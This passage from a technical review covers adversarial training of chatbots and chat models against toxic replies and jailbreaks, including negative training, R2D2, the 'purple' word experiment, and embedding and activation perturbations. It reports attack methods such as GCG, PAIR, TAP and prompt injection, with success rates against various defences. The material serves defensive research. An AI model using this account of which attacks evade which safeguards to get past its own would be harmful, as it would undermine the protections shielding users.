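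The strong push has the advantage of suppressing even an insult that was unlikely to begin with. But the method applies it to every word of a reply until the reply as a whole stops being a hit. A word like "you" gets pushed down in each of the many replies that contain it, and the push doesn't weaken as the word becomes less likely. This probably contributed to the damage, but that is an inference from the formulas, since He and Glass didn't run the same experiment with the unlikelihood loss.

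He and Glass derive their method from the goal of making bad replies less frequent when the model samples, but that goal implies much smaller updates for rare replies. The model gives reply b to input x with frequency P(b | x), whose gradient is P(b | x) × ∇ log P(b | x). A reply that the model would give once in 700 million samples should therefore receive an update 700 million times smaller than ∇ log P(b | x). Sampling replies from the model applies this weighting automatically, because such a reply would almost never come up. In the experiment with malicious replies, however, He and Glass take the reply from a list and apply the update without the weighting.

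Switching to the unlikelihood loss wouldn't entirely protect common words either. Suppose that in "I hate you", "hate" has a probability of 0.02 and "you" has a probability of 0.5 after "I hate". The unlikelihood loss would at first push "you" down 25 times as hard as "hate", although "hate" is the word that makes the sentence hostile.

To address this problem, He and Glass exempted the end marker and six common words ("you", "I", "me", "are", "to" and "do") from the penalty, so in "I hate you" the method penalizes only "hate". This helped, but nearly every word in the malicious replies still lost some probability. They write that training against "I shall take my revenge" would ideally penalize only "take my revenge". They leave open whether the method can really teach a model manners.

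The end marker, which appears in every negative example, caused similar trouble in the experiment with dull replies. When He and Glass penalized it fully, the model wrote long, ungrammatical replies, probably because it had learned not to stop. Exempting it made the replies extremely short, so they settled on a tenth of the normal penalty.

Training may have lastingly damaged the model's use of particular words without much changing its perplexity. Suppose "kill" makes up one word in 1,000 in the Ubuntu chats, where people often discuss killing a process, and training cuts its probability to a tenth everywhere. The average loss would rise by only 0.0023, and perplexity would go from 59.49 to 59.63. Comparing the probability of "kill" in harmless technical sentences before and after training would test for this damage. If it had fallen sharply, the lower hit rate on new threats would be partly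 due to the model avoiding a word rather than a kind of reply.

### Limits of the experiment

New searches failed more often on these models, as supporters of training on found strings had predicted. But gibbs-enum both found the training inputs and tested the trained models, so the models may still be vulnerable to a different search. The search was also less thorough than in the 2018 paper, with five random starts instead of ten and at most five sweeps per start instead of fifty. He and Glass report that larger settings give slightly higher hit rates.

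The malicious replies were short and blunt, and the test list mostly reworded the training list. The results don't show whether a model trained against "you are stupid" would also avoid a longer, subtler insult or a racist remark. No human testers tried to provoke the trained models, so it is unknown whether the training would have helped against someone who has a goal and understands how conversations develop.

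### Tests on transformer chatbots

Later studies tested parts of this procedure on transformer chatbots, but none of those described here trained a chatbot on inputs from a token search and then repeated the search. Perez and colleagues found thousands of questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. They suggested using unlikelihood training to make those replies less likely, citing He and Glass, but left this to future work. Mehrabi and colleagues used token search against a transformer chatbot, but their defense masks words in the conversation without changing the model's weights.

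Two other studies found effective inputs for BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions and then on friendlier conversations, also without retraining it. In *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models*, Yu and Sagae (2021) kept the chatbot's weights fixed and learned a set of internal states that make it write provocative messages to itself. When they penalized unsafe messages, human raters judged 26% of the replies unsafe, compared with 9% normally, although the messages themselves were hardly less safe than before. They used their examples to improve a classifier.

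In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) trained GPT-2 to write questions for BlenderBot and raised the share of offensive replies from 1.7% to 68.9%. However, 83% of the questions in the most successful set contained the same sexual word, so a chatbot trained on that set would learn little about racism or threats.

In *The CRINGE Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a BlenderBot transformer with 400 million parameters on replies and comments that people had labeled as safe or unsafe, without using a search to find negative examples. Unlikelihood training raised the share of safe replies to toxic Wikipedia comments from 59.4% to 86.7%. Replies to ordinary messages became slightly more similar to human ones, so the improvement didn't come from a general loss of ability.

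Their own loss compares each unwanted word with an alternative drawn from the words the model considers most likely at that point. If the unwanted word has probability p and the alternative has probability q, the loss pushes the unwanted word's logit down by

p / (p + q)

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.3, the push is about 0.03. It is strong when the unwanted word is a likely choice and weak when another word is already much more likely. One round of training with this loss gave 94.5% safe replies. For a second round, Adolphs and colleagues had a classifier label the model's own replies and added them to the training data, which raised the share to 99.9%. The same classifier scored the final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that this classifier labels safe, though the method also did well in a separate check with Perspective API. Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023),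 in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, likewise trained chatbots on both safe and unsafe language, and reduced toxicity by up to a factor of four.

In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used DialoGPT to test whether searching for effective inputs is worthwhile. They trained a model to take a reply and generate a message that could have come before it. They gave it chatbots' replies to provocative messages, and kept more than 100,000 of the generated messages that usually drew unsafe replies. They then fine-tuned two versions of DialoGPT to answer provocative messages by changing the subject, one on messages that had drawn unsafe replies at least half the time and the other on less effective messages.

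On a test set with equal numbers of effective and less effective messages, 47.5% of DialoGPT's replies were unsafe before training. This fell to 17.4% after training on the effective messages and 20.7% after training on the less effective ones. The two versions did about equally well on the less effective test messages, so the difference came entirely from the effective ones, where the rates were 21.3% and 28.2%. This supports choosing training inputs for how reliably they elicit abuse, though the benefit was modest, and the training taught the model a safe reply instead of penalizing an unsafe one. Classifiers labeled the replies, and they were right in 86% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand.

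*Why So Toxic?* (2022) tests a chatbot against an attack that was not used in its training. The chatbot was a version of BlenderBot that other researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations in which people respond constructively to rude remarks. The attack used GPT-2 to write questions that were not themselves toxic. Its simplest form drew toxic replies to 6.7% of the questions before the fine-tuning and 2.8% after. For the form that worked best on the fine-tuned model, the rates were 9.9% and 5.7%. Fine-tuning on human-written conversations therefore gave the chatbot partial protection against an automated attack.

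## Training larger chat models on found strings

He and Glass could run a new search for every malicious reply on every pass because their models were small. On a chat model with seven billion weights, one search can take from twenty minutes to many hours, and the search time has shaped most attempts to train such models on found strings. The goal also changed, with most researchers trying to stop models from complying with harmful requests. Only some of those requests ask for harassment or hate speech, so the results apply to toxic text mainly by analogy.

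### A failure without found strings

Jain and colleagues reported discouraging results for adversarial training in 2023, but they trained on harmful requests that people had written to test earlier chat models, not on found strings. They made this substitution because finding strings takes so much computation. Adversarial training of an image classifier usually takes fewer than ten gradient steps to construct each attack. They allowed GCG 513,000 model runs, and they note that a single string can take hours to find even on several GPUs.

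Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on ordinary instructions and, 20% of the time, mixed in a harmful request with a refusal as the correct answer. They needed the ordinary instructions because a model trained only on refusals soon refuses everything. A model trained without the refusals complied with 95% of plain harmful requests and 96% of those with a GCG string. With refusals included in training, the rates were 94% and 96%. When they instead gave the refusals to a model that already followed instructions, the rates were 89% and 95%.

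We can learn little about found strings from these figures, because the training hardly taught the models to refuse even plain requests. If a model already complies 89% of the time, adding a string can raise that rate by at most 11 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues also trained a model on negative examples, raising the probability of a refusal to each harmful request and lowering the log-probability of an inappropriate reply from the same collection. The resulting model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share of harmful requests to 10% and then 5%, the model repeated a single token for almost every prompt. They considered it unusable and didn't report how well it resisted attacks.

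The form of the penalty probably contributed to this collapse. Like He and Glass's negative training, it keeps lowering a reply's probability no matter how rare the reply has become, but it lacks their rule for when to stop.

### A pool of strings that follows the model

Mazeika and colleagues made token search fast enough to use during training by continuing earlier searches. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 inputs, each with a target that is the opening of a compliant reply to a harmful request. At every training step, the algorithm draws eight inputs at random and runs five steps of GCG on each against the current model. It then updates the model's weights on the improved inputs and returns those inputs to the pool for further search.

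Every 50 updates, the algorithm also resets 20% of the pool, which keeps the inputs varied.

A full GCG search takes about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU for a model of this size. R2D2 made 500 updates with eight inputs each, so a full search for every input would have taken 4,000 × 20 minutes, or about 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole run, including the weight updates, took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. On average, each place in the pool came up 22 times and received about 110 search steps.

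Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B. Their training loss has the three terms given earlier: an "away" loss, −log(1 − P(b | x)), which penalizes the harmful target b of a searched input x; a "toward" loss, −log P(s | x), which rewards a fixed refusal s; and the ordinary loss on harmless conversations.

### How much the away loss can do

The away loss is the unlikelihood loss applied to a whole text, and this makes it surprisingly weak. Suppose the target has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 after the ones before it. With greedy decoding, the model would normally write the entire target. But P is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the away loss is also only about 0.001. For a target token with probability p, the gradient of the away loss with respect to its logit is

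P(1 − p) / (1 − P)

which here is about 0.0005. If the penalty applied to each token separately, the gradient would be p, or 0.5, about a thousand times as large. Even averaged over the ten tokens, it would be about a hundred times as large.

The whole-text penalty becomes strong only when the search has made the target very likely. At a probability of 0.95 per token, P is 0.60 and the gradient is 0.075. Mazeika and colleagues define the loss on the whole target. A programmer could easily implement it token by token instead, which would train the model quite differently.

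The toward loss doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the refusal's first token has a probability of 0.01 and the harmful target's first token has a probability of 0.5. The toward loss pushes the refusal token's logit up with a strength of 0.99. Because the probabilities at one position add up to 1, it also pushes every competing token down in proportion to that token's probability. The harmful first token therefore gets a downward push of 0.5, about a thousand times what the whole-text away loss gives it.

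In this example, teaching the model to refuse achieves nearly everything that teaching it not to comply would. Mazeika and colleagues report results only for the combined losses, so we can't tell how much the negatives contributed. Training on the same searched inputs with only the toward loss and the ordinary loss would have answered this.

### What R2D2 achieved

The natural comparison for R2D2 is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model but not trained to refuse harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues ran new searches on the finished R2D2 model rather than reusing strings from training. Their benchmark's rules also bar developers from training on its test requests. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on the 13B version, which had been the most resistant models until then. The table gives the success rates over all 400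 text requests. Its GCG figures differ slightly from those in the paper's text.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Trigger search | 62.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| Handwritten disguises | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

PAIR and TAP use a second language model to repeatedly rewrite a request in fluent language. R2D2 barely resisted these attacks, although it was almost immune to the three token searches. Llama 2, which its developers had trained through several rounds of attacks written by people, resisted fluent attacks much better than R2D2 but resisted GCG much worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may have to include several different kinds of attack.

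R2D2 also learned to refuse plain requests. Of the 200 requests that needed no extra context, Zephyr complied with 83% and R2D2 with 1%. Ordinary refusal training could have produced much of that change, and perhaps much of the resistance to handwritten disguises too, so the improvement against those disguises is not clear evidence that training on gibberish also protects against ordinary language. The comparison with Llama 2 is better evidence that the search itself helped, because Llama 2 refused plain requests about as reliably as R2D2 but was far more vulnerable to GCG. However, the two models also differ in their base model and the rest of their training.

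This training moderately reduced general ability. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation and general knowledge from 1 to 10, R2D2 got 6.0 and a standard chat version of Mistral 7B got 6.5.

R2D2's success against trigger search and AutoPrompt is not fully independent evidence of robustness, because the versions tested borrow ideas from GCG. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) criticizes earlier training against GCG-style attacks for omitting searches that propose tokens in other ways, such as with a masked language model.

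Mazeika and colleagues also found that GCG couldn't reach a low loss on R2D2, but a failed search is weak evidence that harmful strings have become rare. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) compares R2D2 with supervised fine-tuning on a 7B model and finds that R2D2 reduces the success rate of fixed-source attacks to zero early in training, though a model that resists every attack in a fixed collection can still fail against a new search.

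### Forbidding a single word

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) demonstrated this with a harmless output in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They tried to train chat models never to write the word "purple". A program can check this rule perfectly, so classifier errors and disagreements about offensiveness don't affect the results.

The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, along with one answer that used it and one that avoided it. They trained three 7B chat models on these pairs using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. Let m be how much the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities has grown since training began. The loss is

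−log σ(βm)

where β is a chosen weight and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The rejected reply serves as a training negative, but the push weakens as the difference grows. With β = 0.3, its strength is 0.15 at m = 0 and 0.0007 at m = 20. DPO therefore has the brake that Jain and colleagues' update lacked, although, like R2D2, it trains on good and bad replies together.

Before training, the models avoided the word "purple" on 11% to 15% of the test questions, and after training they avoided it on all of them. Kim and colleagues then used GCG to search for strings that make a reply begin with "Purple". With these strings added to the questions, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Training on ordinary questions gave almost no protection against these strings, even for a rule this simple.

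The researchers then trained the models on found strings. According to the paper's appendix, they collected 30 strings per model, used 20 for training and kept 10 for testing. They added a training string to half the questions and continued with DPO. The table shows how often the models avoided the word after this second round.

| Model | Questions alone | Unseen strings from the earlier search | Strings from a new search |
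|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

A new search on the retrained model got around the defense almost every time. The middle column alone would suggest a complete success because none of its ten strings had appeared in training, but those strings came from the same search on the same earlier model as the training strings. Kim and colleagues trained on a fixed set of strings, so their result doesn't show what would happen if the strings kept changing during training, as in R2D2.

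The new searches needed more effort on one model, the instruction-tuned LLaMA. GCG needed 20 tokens and 100 steps before any training, 100 tokens and 500 steps after the ordinary DPO training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after training on strings. Vicuna showed no such increase. A 100-token string took an average of 1,000 steps before the training on strings, and the best one afterwards took 500.

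Llama 2 Chat was the hardest model to attack. When the researchers kept the markers that normally surround a user's message, the closest they got was the target word in unusual capitalization, such as "PUrPLE". GCG succeeded after they removed the markers. Someone running the model on their own computer can remove them, but a user of a typical chat service cannot.

Training on strings also made the models follow the rule less often in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and measured how often the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple. The rate fell from 98% to 68% for LLaMA, from nearly 100% to 25% for Vicuna and from 99% to 73% for Llama 2. Vicuna's 25% is hardly better than its 24% before any training. This contradicts the hope that negatives collected with gibberish would also help with fluent input.

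The size of this drop is less certain than its direction. The researchers chose the settings for the first round of training partly by the models' performance in French, but chose those for the second round by performance on English questions, with and without strings. Different settings in the second round might have preserved more of the French performance.

Collecting the strings took much more computation than the training. Kim and colleagues report an average of 12 GPU-hours per string, while their first round of DPO took less than one GPU-hour per model. At that rate, 30 strings would take about 360 GPU-hours, nearly three times the whole R2D2 run. They point out that a filter on the output solves the problem completely, because it only has to look for one word.

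If even a forbidden word is hard to remove, a developer can't easily tell when a model has become safe from strings found by search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, recommends adversarial training as the basic defense but says it isn't enough alone. It also repeats a warning that nobody may be able to check whether the problem is solved, because the strings are so hard to find.

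### Training on perturbed embeddings

Researchers have looked for ways to train without searching for strings at all. One is the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, which alters the embeddings of a harmful request instead of its tokens. Let E be the request's embeddings and δ a change to them. For a harmful reply b, the inner search looks for

max over δ of log P(b | E + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε limits the size of the change. The algorithm takes a few gradient steps and shrinks δ back to the limit whenever it grows too large. It then trains the model to refuse despite the change. No candidate tokens have to be tested, so each attack takes a handful of model runs instead of thousands.

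Xhonneux and colleagues found that this training substantially improved the resistance of five chat models to GCG and to two attacks that use readable text. The unwanted output was again compliance with harmful requests. It isn't obvious why the training protects a model against real strings. In the earlier two-number example, the token at (1, 0) had a neighbor at (1.5, 0.5), about 0.71 away. With an ε of 0.1, the allowed region around the first token contains no other token, so the training never covers replacing one token with another.

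Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt. They derive a bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and this bound falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. Real chat models are far more complicated, so the result makes the protection plausible but doesn't guarantee it. They also propose a variant of the training that better balances resistance to attacks with usefulness.

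MixAT, a 2025 method, adds some attacks on real tokens to embedding-space training and takes about as long as training on embeddings alone, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). That paper's own method, WARDEN, keeps the embedding attack but gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst.

### Perturbing activations inside the model

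Latent adversarial training uses the same two alternating steps but perturbs the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) aimed the perturbations at particular unwanted behaviors and released a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse more reliably.

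This kind of attack can put a model into internal states that no real string would produce. Training against it may therefore prepare the model for failures that token search misses, but may also target failures that cannot occur.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) uses a more specific perturbation, based on the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues found that GCG strings tend to work by moving a model's state along this direction, away from refusal. A trainer can imitate that effect directly, without running a search, and teach the model to refuse anyway. The method did not make the model overcautious on harmless exam questions, refusing at most 0.1% of them.

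The right perturbation depends on the model, however. On Gemma 2B, harmless prompts have values near zero along the refusal direction, so setting a harmful prompt's value to zero makes it look harmless. On Llama 3 8B, the harmless values aren't centered near zero. Setting a harmful prompt's value to zero doesn't always stop that model from refusing, and it may push the internal state outside its normal range.

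### Comparing the costs

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches directly in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, though on classifiers rather than chat models. They built the classifiers from language models and trained them to label film reviews, detect spam or check passwords. The unwanted output was a wrong label, so the experiment measures efficiency and resistance to strings found by search but doesn't involve toxic text or harmful requests.

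The table shows how often GCG made the film-review classifiers assign the wrong label. The last column gives the computation per training step on Llama 3.1 8B, in trillions of operations.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 97% | 99% | 97% | – |
| R2D2 (searched strings) | 58% | 35% | 19% | 3,750 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% | 185 |
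| Perturbed activations | 2% | 10% | 14% | 167 |
| He and colleagues' method | 15% | 26% | 33% | 140 |

On all three models, training on perturbed activations protected better against GCG than training on GCG's own strings. It required about 4% as much computation per step on Llama and about a fifth as much on the two smaller models. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training. R2D2 therefore compares worst when a limited budget allows few rounds, as is usual with large models.

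Their own method also perturbs activations but reduces the work in two ways. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to the internal state h at one layer:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R selects a few directions in the state, Rh is the state's current position along them, and Wh + b is the corrected position. Everything outside those directions stays the same. For example, suppose h is (2, 1, 5), R selects only the first number, and the corrected position Wh + b is 0.5. The new state is then (0.5, 1, 5). On Llama, this required training only 0.0066% as many parameters as the full model has.

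He and colleagues also save computation in the attack by computing the perturbations on a smaller copy of the model and applying them to the full model. To make the copy, they remove the quarter of the neurons in certain layers that have the least influence on the loss. On Pythia, this raised GCG's success rate only from 26% to 33%, while removing a random quarter of the neurons raised it to 95%. Removing half of the neurons raised it to 89%, even when they kept the most influential ones, because the attacks no longer carried over to the full model.

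Together, the two changes reduced the computation per step by an average of 29.6% compared with ordinary training on perturbed activations, but they also weakened the protection somewhat. When Qwen was trained this way, GCG succeeded 26% of the time, while strings of randomly sampled tokens succeeded 38% of the time. He and colleagues suspect that the perturbations used in training resemble gradient-guided attacks more than random ones.

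Training on attacks that take less compute to generate doesn't always produce a better defense. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a chat model reads. The unwanted output is a response that follows those instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO training on a fixed set of text attacks reduced their success rate to 1.8%. Six versions of embedding-space training, which used ten adjustable embeddings in place of attack tokens, left it between 2.2% and 7.0%. *SecPO* uses text attacks in the rest of its experiments, both because of this result and because the attackers it considers can send a model only text.
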